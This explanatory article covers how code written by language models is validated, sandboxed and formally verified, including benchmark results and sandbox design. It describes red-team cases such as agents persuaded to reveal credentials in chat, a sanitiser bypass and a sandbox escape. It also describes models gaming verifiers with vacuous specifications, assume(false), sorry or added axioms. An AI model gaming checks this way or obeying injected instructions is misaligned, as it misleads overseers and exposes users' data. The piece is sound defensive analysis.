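WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack, a pile of values with access only at the top, and put their results back on it. The validator doesn't need to know the values. It tracks only their types, such as `i32` for a 32-bit integer. Here is how it would check three instructions that add 5 to a variable:

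| Instruction | What it does | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `local.get 0` | Puts an integer variable on the stack | `i32` |
| `i32.const 5` | Puts the number 5 on the stack | `i32`, `i32` |
| `i32.add` | Replaces two integers with their sum | `i32` |

Without the second line, `i32.add` would have only one value to add, and the validator would reject the program. It would also reject the program if the second value were a floating-point number.

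Unrestricted jumps could defeat this method because the stack might hold different types each time execution reached the same instruction. WebAssembly therefore allows only structured control flow. Blocks, loops and conditionals nest inside one another, and a branch can go only to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop. The validator can check each branch against the types required at its destination, so it needs only one pass through the code.

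By the type soundness theorem, a valid WebAssembly program always has a next step that the standard defines, unless it has finished with results of the declared types or stopped with an error (a "trap" or, in newer versions, an uncaught exception). Its behaviour is therefore never undefined. Conrad Watt gave a machine-checked proof of this in 2018. While working on it, he found several mistakes in the official specification, which its developers then corrected.

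Part of the protection comes while the program runs. The validator usually can't know which memory address an instruction will use, so the software that runs the program, called the engine, makes sure each access stays within the program's memory. If an address is too high, the program traps.

The validator rejects programs with mismatched types, branches to blocks that don't enclose them, or references to variables that don't exist. These restrictions are a small burden on programmers, because compilers can translate ordinary code into the permitted form. The larger limitation is that soundness doesn't rule out every bug. A valid program can loop forever, and a C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overrun one of its own buffers and corrupt its own data, because it is allowed to write to all of that memory. The guarantee also depends on the engine following the standard.

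### The eBPF verifier tracks what each register can hold

eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or measure performance, for example. The programs run with the kernel's privileges, so one stray write could corrupt the whole machine. Native Client and WebAssembly leave the limits on memory access to the hardware or the engine. The eBPF verifier tries to settle most of them before the program runs.

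It does this by simulating the program along its possible paths. For each register, it records whether the contents are a number or a pointer (a memory address). If they are a number, it also records the smallest and largest possible values. Suppose a program takes one byte from a network packet and uses it to look up an entry in a list of 16:

1. The program reads the byte *i*. The verifier records a range of 0 to 255.
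2. The program tests whether *i* is below 16. On the branch where the test succeeds, the range becomes 0 to 15. On the other, it becomes 16 to 255.
3. On the first branch, the program reads entry *i*. Every value from 0 to 15 is inside the list, so the verifier accepts the access.

Without the test, the verifier would reject the program, even if no real packet ever contained a byte above 15.

The method is sound if the recorded range always includes the true value. Suppose an operation *f* turns a number *x* into *f*(*x*), and the verifier replaces the range [*l*, *u*] with [*l*′, *u*′]. Then it needs

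$$l \le x \le u \;\Rightarrow\; l' \le f(x) \le u'.$$

The verifier may reject a safe program if the new range is too wide, or accept a dangerous one if the range is too narrow.

An accepted program is supposed to finish, access only permitted memory, never read uninitialised data, and call only approved kernel functions with suitable arguments. These properties are design goals, whereas Native Client's and WebAssembly's guarantees are theorems about a stated set of rules.

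The verifier rejects any program if it can't establish these properties, including programs with a pointer that might be null or a loop that it can't show will end. It also rejects a program if the check reaches a limit of a million simulated instructions. A correct program can therefore be rejected because the compiler arranged the code so that the verifier could no longer determine a value's range, and programmers sometimes add a redundant test to get the code accepted.

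Acceptance establishes little about what a program does with its permitted access. A monitoring program can record passwords, and a network filter can discard every packet, without breaking any of the verifier's rules. The approved kernel functions can also contain bugs.

### Letting the producer supply the proof

The eBPF verifier has to find its own argument that each access is safe, and it rejects the program if it can't, even when the programmer knows a good one. George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, lets the program's producer supply the argument. The recipient only has to check it:

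1. The recipient publishes a safety policy as rules in formal logic, such as which addresses a program may read.
2. The recipient's software turns the program into a logical formula, called a verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of that formula and sends it with the program.
4. The recipient recomputes the formula from the program it received, and a small checker goes through the proof step by step.

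For the list of 16 entries, the formula has to connect the program's test to the access that follows it. For a byte *i*, which is never negative, the formula is

$$0 \le i \;\wedge\; i < 16 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i \le 15.$$

For a loop, the producer also supplies an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass, such as "*i* is between 0 and 16". The proof must show that the invariant is true at the start of the first pass and that each pass preserves it.

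No search procedure can prove every safe program safe, but checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The recipient of a program and its proof doesn't need to trust the producer or the producer's tools. If an attacker alters the program on the way, the recipient computes a new formula to be proved, and the old proof usually doesn't prove it. If it does, the altered program also obeys the safety policy. The recipient still has to trust the policy, the software that computes the formula and the proof checker.

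Yee and colleagues describe Native Client's validator as an application of this idea. A Native Client program carries no written proof, but the modified compiler inserts the alignment and rounding that the validator checks for. This approach would also suit a language model, which could write proofs as well as programs. The checker would reject a wrong proof, which would do no other harm. Someone would still have to write the policy, and a proof about memory access doesn't show that a chart counts refunds correctly.

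### When the checker itself has a bug

A mistake in the verifier can undo the whole guarantee, and the eBPF verifier has had several serious ones:

| Vulnerability | What the verifier got wrong |
|---|---|
| CVE-2020-8835 | The possible values of a register after 32-bit operations |
| CVE-2021-3490 | The 32-bit ranges after operations on individual bits |
| CVE-2023-2163 | Which paths it could skip because it had already checked equivalent ones |

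In each case, the verifier could accept a program that read and wrote kernel memory outside its limits. The first two violate the range condition above, because the recorded range left out values the register could hold. Such bugs are one reason many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default. That makes the verifier less useful against attackers, whom a sound check ought to stop.

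Native Client's theorem concerned the design, not the C code that Google shipped, so it didn't prevent programming mistakes. Yee and colleagues report that their early tests exposed critical defects in the implementation. Google then held a public contest in 2009, and the entrants found more.

Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *RockSalt*, responded by building a new checker for Native Client and proving it correct in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Under their theorem, if the checker accepts a program and the browser loads it properly, with separate regions for code and data, the program reads and writes only its permitted data and runs only its permitted code.

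A state is "locally safe" if the memory limits and the code are unchanged and the checker recognised the next instruction. Morrisett and colleagues prove that, from any such state, the program reaches another locally safe state after one instruction, or after two when it rounds a jump target and then jumps. A program that starts in a locally safe state therefore can't ever break the policy.

To prove anything about x86 code, the team needed an exact description of what the instructions do. The definitions took about 5,000 lines and the proofs another 10,000, for a checker of only about 80 lines. The team compared the description with real processors on more than 10 million instruction instances. Those tests missed a wrong bit in a rarely used form of one instruction, which made its encoding overlap with another's. The team found the error when they tried and failed to prove that every sequence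 of bytes can be decoded in only one way.

RockSalt, the verified checker, is also fast. On the machine code from a generated C program of about 200,000 lines, it took 0.24 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.90. An earlier verified system for another type of processor took about two and a half hours to check 300 instructions, according to Morrisett and colleagues, because it ran a general-purpose theorem prover on each program. RockSalt needed the difficult proof only once, for the checker itself, so each new program needs only a fast scan.

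The proof does not cover the C version of the checker, which the team translated by hand in under 100 lines and tested. That version agreed with Google's checker on more than 2,000 small programs. The description of x86 also omits floating-point arithmetic, interrupts and concurrent programs. Even so, RockSalt is strong evidence that a checker can be both fast and provably sound, at least when the policy is simple enough to check in 80 lines of code. By comparison, the main source file of the eBPF verifier has around 20,000 lines.

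### The guarantee ends where the host's functions begin

A WebAssembly program can open a file or send a message only by calling a function supplied by its host, the application running it. If the host supplies a function that deletes any file by name, a valid program can delete the sales table. Validation checks that the program passes arguments of the right types, but not that the function is safe to offer.

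Terrarium, a tool from the AI company Cohere, ran untrusted Python, including code written by language models. It used Pyodide, a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, inside a JavaScript host process. WebAssembly validation applies to the interpreter. The interpreter reads a generated Python program as data, so nothing validates the program separately.

In April 2026, CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) described how code could escape the Terrarium sandbox. The host gave the sandboxed code a stand-in for an object that web browsers normally provide. Because the stand-in was an ordinary JavaScript object, it inherited properties from the host's own objects. Sandboxed code could follow that inheritance to the host process and run commands there with full administrator rights inside the container. It could then read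 secrets and reach databases on the same network. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The advisory attributes the flaw to how the host set up the object and describes no failure of WebAssembly validation. As in PandasAI, untrusted code used something it was allowed to access to reach something it wasn't. A host can reduce this risk by passing only text and numbers across the boundary. For example, the sales application could supply one function that returns the table as text and another that accepts the finished chart.

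According to the CERT Coordination Center, version 1.0.1 contains the fix and is the last release, because Cohere has archived the project. But CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026) lists 1.0.1 as affected. Either way, there will be no more patches, so anyone still using Terrarium would do better to move to a maintained tool.

### STELP restricts Python and measures the result

Most developers want generated programs in Python, which was not designed for checking. *STELP*, published by researchers at the bank Capital One in January 2026, describes a system that tries to make a subset of Python safe to run.

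STELP first parses the program and rejects any syntax outside a subset the developer has chosen. It then goes through the syntax tree one statement at a time and carries out each operation with its own functions, instead of handing the text to Python in the usual way. These functions keep the original logic but check every function call against an allowlist and limit loops, nesting and running time. Calls to outside tools go through a separate service with its own time limits.

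To test STELP, the researchers started with 164 short, harmless programs from HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B insert 12 kinds of weakness, such as running user input as code or looping forever, and people removed the unsuitable results, leaving 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 161 of the 164 harmless ones correctly. Meta's CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

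The comparison's setup favours STELP. Its developers built the configuration by finding the minimum permissions that the 164 harmless programs needed, then tuned it a little further. The unsafe programs were altered copies of those programs, so an inserted function usually fell outside the allowlist. CodeShield had no such preparation and, according to the paper, supports only two of the 12 kinds of weakness.

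The reasons for the 470 blocks also show that some were less impressive than others:

| What stopped the unsafe program | Programs |
|---|---|
| A function that wasn't on the allowlist | 311 |
| A `while True` loop | 70 |
| An import that wasn't on the allowlist | 22 |
| The time limit | 19 |
| Limits on call depth or nested loops | 13 |
| Syntax outside the permitted subset | 5 |
| An ordinary error, such as a missing dictionary key or division by zero | 30 |

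The 30 programs in the last row crashed. Many would probably have crashed in ordinary Python too, and a different input might have avoided the error. Counting a crash as a block makes sense if the only goal is to stop the program, but a crash isn't evidence that STELP recognised anything unsafe.

STELP supports its safety claim with test results and offers no proof. Even if every block is counted, zero misses in 470 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, on programs made in the same way. The result sets no such limit for an attacker who studies the configuration. A proof would need a precise policy and would have to show that no permitted combination of operations can break it. The tested configuration allows attribute access and the `random` module, which Hugging Face warns can give access to `os`, a module that can run system commands. STELP's checks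 on each call may well block that route, but the test can't establish that they block every route.

There is better evidence that STELP leaves good programs unchanged. It produced the expected output on all 361 programs that fitted the configuration. In a timing test on 262 programs, it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and at most about half a second. The configuration didn't include pandas, so the sales application would need a more permissive one, and the perfect block rate and other results might not hold there.

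Because STELP checks some rules only as each statement runs, it can also stop a program too late. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds a record to a database and then attempts a forbidden import. STELP blocks the import when it reaches that line, after the program has changed the database.

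## Can model-written code be proved to do what was asked?

Validators like Native Client's enforce one fixed policy on every program and cannot detect whether a chart counts refunds as sales. A proof about a particular program can rule out such an error if someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what that program must do. Language models can now write code together with such proofs, and on some benchmarks they complete nearly every task. The specification is often the weak part, because it may leave out most of what the user wanted.

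### Preconditions and postconditions

The standard way to write such a claim, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, is a triple:

$$\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$$

It means that if the precondition *P* holds before the code *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* holds afterwards. Take the triple {*x* ≥ 0} *y* := *x* + 1 {*y* > 0}. To check it, we replace *y* in the postcondition with the value the code gives it, and then show that the precondition implies the result:

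$$x \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x + 1 > 0.$$

This is an arithmetic claim with no code left in it. A tool can work backwards through a longer program in the same way, one statement at a time, but each loop needs an invariant, as in proof-carrying code.

A triple is trivially true if either condition in the definition is never met. If no input satisfies *P*, the triple is true of any code, however harmful. If *C* never finishes, the triple is true whatever *Q* is, so a full proof of correctness must also show that *C* finishes.

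### How Dafny, Verus and Lean check a proof

Dafny is a programming language in which the author writes preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. Its verifier turns the program and these clauses into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, usually Z3, which searches for values that would make a formula false. If it establishes that none exist, the formula is proved. Often the solver can't decide, and the author has to add invariants and intermediate assertions. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. It also has to handle machine arithmetic, where adding two large numbers can overflow.

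Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The author states a theorem about a function and builds the proof with commands called tactics. A bug in a tactic doesn't put the result at risk, because the tactic has to produce a complete proof, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. An ordinary Lean proof depends only on the kernel, while a Dafny or Verus proof depends on a large solver, but Lean leaves more of the work to the author.

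### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose the sales application needs a function that sorts the regions' growth figures, and the developer specifies only that the output is sorted. Here is a Dafny method that meets the specification:

```dafny
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
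}
```

The `ensures` clause requires that no element is larger than a later one. The body ignores the growth figures and returns an empty list. An empty list has no elements in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the method. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not fix this, because a list of zeros is also sorted. The developer needs to add that the output is a permutation of the input, with the same values the same number of times:

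```dafny
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

Dafny now rejects the method. A given list of numbers has only one ascending order, so the two clauses together fully determine the output. A proof of both covers every possible list, which no set of tests can do.

The two clauses still leave out a lot, including any limit on running time. A method that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one would satisfy both. With 20 regions there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. *P³* (2026), which describes a way of planning code and proof together, reports that agents sometimes satisfy a benchmark's specification with exponential-time algorithms.

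Both clauses concern only the relation between `input` and `output`, so a method could sort the figures correctly, delete `sales.csv`, and still satisfy them. To rule this out, the specification has to cover effects too. If *F* is the contents of the disk before the run and *F*′ the contents afterwards, the developer can add the postcondition *F*′ = *F*. The proof then also needs an accurate description of what every library function does to *F*. Another option is to use Lean, whose type system separates calculations from actions. A function that takes a list and returns a list can't touch files by ordinary means, because file operations have a different type. An author can get around this by linking the function to outside code, so anyone who relies on the type has to check for that too.

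### What the proof takes for granted

Anyone who relies on a proved program trusts the specification, the checker, the software that compiles and runs the program, and the assumptions about its environment. Several of these have been tested with lean-zip, a compression library.

AI agents wrote lean-zip in Lean as a version of zlib, a library that a great deal of software uses to compress data. In slides from June, Lean (2026) presents a central theorem about it, which holds for data up to a chosen size:

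$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

The theorem alone does not rule out two functions that return their input unchanged, but lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite, which makes such a trivial solution unlikely.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker would not know about the proofs, and set a Claude agent to work on what remained. The agent ran the code on mutated and malformed inputs 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified application code. It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, which could reserve far too little memory for a very large request. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. It trusted a size stated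 in the file, so a tiny archive could make the program run out of memory. Nobody had written any theorems about that part.

The compiler can also undermine a proof directly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. For one extreme input, a function that cuts text into pieces gave one result by its logical definition and a different one when compiled. Lean has an option that lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so the company could prove both results, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind any theorem, and here the list shows that the proof relied on the compiler.

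Several people have written independent kernels for Lean, so a cautious user can check a proof with more than one. That protects against a bug in one kernel, but if the specification requires only that a sorting function's output be in order, every kernel would accept a valid proof that a function returning an empty list meets it.

### How often models succeed

For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications. In "vericoding", a model receives a specification and has to write both the code and a proof that the code meets it. Each of nine models had five tries on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages between tries.

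| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean rates leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The paper's headline figure for Dafny, 82%, is the share of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved, so a developer who used a single model should have expected a lower rate. Solutions were short, typically under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did worse in Lean because their Lean training had mostly been in mathematics.

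Results in Lean have since improved a lot. The nine models together solved 25.4% of the 189 tasks in Verina, one of the benchmark's Lean collections. In March 2026, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported 55% on a version of Verina with a small computing budget, and in August *P³* reached 72.0% with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 59.3% for the same model without the joint planning. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested agents on 100 software verification tasks in Lean. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 at a high effort setting without special tools.

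These successes depend heavily on the set-up and the tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the 2025 Lean tasks on ten newer models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6%, and three models solved none. Classical algorithms, especially those on graphs and advanced data structures, are also harder than typical benchmark tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on a set of classical algorithms and measured success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

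All of these tests give the model a formal specification, but the sales application starts from a question in English. VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, is closer to that because the model must write the specification as well as the code and the proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report an end-to-end success rate of 7.79% for their own system on the larger part of the benchmark. They cite earlier results of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. The budgets differed, so these figures are weak evidence for ranking the systems, but all three rates are very low.

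### Proofs that establish almost nothing

A verifier's approval is worthless if the text it approved contains a loophole. Researchers look for several:

| Loophole | Effect | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition, or `ensures true` | The proof covers nothing about the result | Require a postcondition that refers to the specification |
| `requires false` | The claim applies to no input | Reject the clause |
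| `assume(false)` in Dafny or Verus | Anything after it counts as proved | Search for assumptions |
| `sorry` or `admit` in Lean | An unfinished proof compiles, with a warning | Search for the words or list the theorem's axioms |
| A new `axiom` in Lean | An unproved claim counts as given | List the theorem's axioms |

A search for forbidden words is another blocklist, with the same weakness as `validate_code`. Bursuc and colleagues worried that a model would open a comment in one part of a file and close it in a later part, commenting out the specification in between, but no model did. Listing the axioms is a better check because the list depends on the finished proof, not on how its author wrote it.

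Training can encourage these loopholes. If a model is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its specification, it may learn to write empty ones, since an empty specification that passes scores higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward for `ensures true`, `requires false`, added assumptions or changes to the original code.

Missing postconditions can be extremely common. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve Python problems by writing Dafny first, using another team's published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program stops, but not whether its answer is right. The model was not cheating, because the example in its prompt had no postcondition either. The programs were mostly good, with 92.6% passing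 the benchmark's basic tests, but a user could have inferred almost nothing about that from a "verified" label.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that named a predicate or function from the specification. Vempaty and colleagues propose checking for such a name as a quick test, which takes under 10 milliseconds. The test can reject a good postcondition that is written out in full instead of using a name from the specification, and it can accept a useless one. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is not negative. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies that predicate.

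The team's system enforces this test on every part of a program. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on VeriContest. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust, so the figures are not a direct count of bad specifications. A stricter check runs the postcondition to see whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed this check and the benchmark's others.

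Added assumptions make a smaller difference where researchers have measured their effect. In the *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* tests, Opus 5 at low effort solved 99 tasks under the benchmark's rules and 87 under a strict policy on axioms.

People write faulty specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents work through CLEVER, a Lean benchmark in which people wrote the reference specification for each of 161 short functions. The agents had to support any complaint about a reference with an argument or a counterexample. The audit found arguable errors in 80 references, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. For another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable reading. The best agents solved up to 96.2% of the problems with sound specifications, so the specifications had become a bigger obstacle than the proofs.

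Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from another language. That is a much lower rate than in CLEVER, but the sample had only five solutions per language and source.

### An audit in layers

*From Language Models to Control Policies* combines syntax checks, proofs and tests on 174 model-written controllers for a simulated steel mill. Before each pass through the rollers, a controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The first of five layers is a set of 29 syntax checks. The second tracks the range of each value, as the eBPF verifier does. The third is a list of 11 requirements. In the fourth, Z3 tries to prove that the controller meets them for every input within stated ranges, and the fifth uses 207 inputs to test whatever Z3 can't handle.

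| Method | Main findings across the 174 controllers |
|---|---|
| Syntax checks | 45% contain a division without a guard against zero |
| Range tracking | For 55%, it can't confirm that the reduction in thickness stays within bounds |
| Z3 proofs | All 174 meet three safety requirements; two can roll faster when the force is higher, which a fourth requirement forbids |
| Tests | 92 never adjust the speed to force or temperature; 13 sometimes thin a thicker slab by less |

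The three safety requirements are that a controller never thins the slab below its target, never exceeds the limit for one pass, and never outputs a negative reduction. To prove a requirement, the tool translates the controller into constraints and uses Z3 to search for an input that violates it. For a requirement such as "higher force, lower speed", it gives Z3 two copies of the controller that differ only in the force. The whole audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

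The controller with the highest score passed all three safety proofs but failed to finish the job in 5 of 42 new scenarios. It has a special rule for the last pass, which a tiny difference in thickness can switch off. With a target of 5 mm, it takes 2.0 mm off a 7.00 mm slab and finishes. For a 7.05 mm slab, it requests only 0.7 mm, and the simulator ignores any request below 1 mm. In the failed scenarios, the controller repeated such a request until time ran out. The safety proofs were still correct, because ignored requests can't make a slab too thin. The requirements didn't include making progress, and one extra line requiring it would have caught the fault.

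The requirements also cover only what the controller requests, not the resulting strain on the mill. Over 81 ordinary scenarios, the best controller exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for a simple human-written controller.

Running the audit on so many controllers also exposed false proofs. When the tool couldn't translate a line, it sometimes kept a variable's old value. It then "proved" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. These included the best controller, for which the 7.05 mm slab is a counterexample. The 207 tests had missed that violation too. Another proof compared a formula with itself, so it succeeded for all 174 controllers. After the correction, it succeeded for 98.

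### The argument over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs like these for AI systems that act in the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on risk instead of a certainty. If *W* is the world model and *S* the specification, it could take the form

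$$\Pr_W(\text{the system violates } S) \le \varepsilon.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover the effects that matter to the specification, not the whole world. Where the model can't be exact, it must allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. For the rule "delete no files", it would need to cover every operation that changes the disk. Max Tegmark, a co-author of their paper, also worked on the vericoding benchmark, which is based on the expectation that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. Results since then support that expectation, at least for short programs.

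Critics doubt that the other two parts will follow. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only as far as the model of the world is accurate. He thinks the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, are far too physically and biologically complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. A second doubt is about human intent, because a phrase like "do no harm" has no agreed formal meaning and faster provers don't change that.

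The steel mill example partly supports both sides. The mill is a small, well-understood system with ten input values, and the audit established useful facts about every controller in a fraction of a second. But the audit did not cover progress or strain, and several controllers crashed when a test raised the limit for one pass to 60 mm, above the 50 mm assumed in the audit. If experts miss such things in a simulated mill, a specification for an AI system with internet access will probably have much larger gaps.

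The errors in CLEVER support the critics less than they seem to, because those specifications had to describe everything a function should return, while a safety specification can be much narrower. People can also correct a narrow specification once and reuse it for years. In the sales application, the rule "change no file except the chart" would apply to every program the model writes, but the question "Which region grew fastest?" would need a new specification covering refunds and the exact meaning of growth. The manager would have to check that specification without being able to read Dafny.

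## What must surround a validator when the code runs?

A proof covers only what is in its specification, and most programs that the sales application runs will have no proof. Some of these programs will do things nobody wanted. The developer can limit the damage by restricting what every program can do while it runs, including any that `validate_code` wrongly accepted.

NVIDIA, whose red team got around the sanitiser in PandasAI, treats a sandbox as the only reliable boundary and sanitisation as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer that reduces opportunistic attacks. A sanitiser has to recognise every way of writing a forbidden operation, while a sandbox can block the operation itself. For example, if a sales table isn't in the sandbox, a program running there can't delete it, however the program is written.

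NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives another reason. An application can inspect a command before it starts, but can't control the programs that the command launches. Limits set in the operating system apply to the command and all of those programs.

Let *R* be the set of effects that a sandbox makes possible, and *D* the set that the policy forbids. If

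$$R \cap D = \varnothing,$$

then no program in the sandbox can violate the policy, whatever its text. An allowlist of names has to meet a similar condition, but there the developer has to examine everything a program can reach through libraries such as pandas. *R* depends on the sandbox's settings, the operating system and any outside services the program can contact, so the developer can work it out once for all programs.

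### Harm that a sandbox allows

The condition can't hold when the sandbox can't distinguish a harmful effect from a useful one. A correct chart and a chart that counts refunds as sales are both image files, so a sandbox that allows one allows the other. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly leaves inaccurate or manipulated output to the user.

A program can also misuse data it has permission to read. If its copy of the table includes customers' email addresses, it could follow an injected instruction to print them in tiny letters on the chart, and everyone who received the chart would have them.

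NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's red team used a similar route when it tested working AI agents. Network limits stopped the team from sending credentials out directly, but the agents could still read them, and the team persuaded the agents to reveal several in the chat. The operators couldn't close that channel, because users needed it to talk to the agents.

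NVIDIA's position is therefore convincing for damage to anything outside the sandbox, but much weaker for wrong answers and for data the program needs.

### Five layers, in the order to decide them

Suppose some customers pay in foreign currencies, so a program sometimes needs current exchange rates. The developer could protect the sales application with these layers:

| Layer | Choice for the sales application | Harm it stops |
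|---|---|---|
| Authority | The program gets a copy of four columns (region, date, amount and currency) and no passwords | Deleting the real sales table or leaking email addresses |
| Isolation | Each program runs in a new virtual machine | Reading the application's memory or another manager's data |
| File and network limits | The program can write to one folder and contact only the exchange-rate service | Changing other files or sending figures to an attacker's server |
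| Execution monitor | The program loses network access once it opens the sales data | Hiding sales figures in a request for exchange rates |
| Inspection of results | The application accepts one image and a list of totals, and compares the totals with its own | Delivering a script with the chart, or leaving out a region |

The program's authority should be decided first because the other decisions depend on it. For example, the list of files it may open depends on which data the task needs. The application can query the database itself so that the program never needs the password. If a task requires a credential, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived one that covers only that task. An agent should also have no more access than the person using it. If a manager may see only the northern region's sales, the agent should get a copy of only those sales.

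The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project described in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, ranks leaving a resource out of the sandbox as the strongest way to restrict access to it. On its scale of 0 to 4, a limit scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the program can ignore it, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings, 3 if the operating system's kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

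The developer then chooses how to separate the program from the machine. An ordinary container, such as a Docker container, gives the program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel can give the program control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the program would also have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. gVisor provides a level of separation between that of a container and a virtual machine by using a separate program to handle most requests to the kernel. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel.

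A new virtual machine for each program also prevents one run from affecting the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a reused workspace can keep generated files, installed packages and running processes. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes one virtual machine per user. This keeps managers' data apart but doesn't by itself remove what earlier runs left behind.

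NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block an agent's code from contacting arbitrary sites, writing outside its workspace, or changing configuration files anywhere. The last limit matters because other programs may run configuration files later, outside the sandbox. The developer should also limit the code's time and memory, so that an endless loop can't occupy the server.

The monitor's rule in the table is a version of Schneider's policy against sending messages after reading a file. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux tool that supports such rules. It lets the application watch the program's requests to the operating system and tighten the limits while the program runs. The developer should tell the model to fetch the exchange rates before opening the table, so that the rule doesn't stop harmless programs.

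Inspection is the only layer in the table that can catch a wrong answer. If a program leaves out the northern region, its total won't match the application's. Comparing the totals catches refunds counted as sales only if the application handles refunds correctly, and it wouldn't catch a chart with two labels swapped.

### Holding back results until someone has checked them

In a design with a commit boundary, a program's results take effect only after a check. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives this procedure for generated code:

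1. Parse the code and reject it if it contains a syntax error.
2. Estimate its risk with a static analyser that looks at system calls, network use and file access.
3. If the risk is high, block the code or ask a person to approve it.
4. Run the code in a container with limits on time, memory and network access.
5. Check the output, record the code and its result, and release the result.

Commit Boundary combines a validator with a sandbox, but the published evaluation doesn't establish how much protection it adds. The evaluation tested a module with six defences, including Commit Boundary, and the average attack success rate fell from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios. An earlier paper, *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), reports a fall from 52.8% to 12.4% on 847 scenarios and attributes it to AttestMCP, which authenticates and restricts an agent's tool calls. Commit Boundary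 may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the improvement.

There is better evidence for Caper, which Wu, Chen and colleagues designed for coding agents' shell commands (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there, and holds back the output. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A second model then compares those effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

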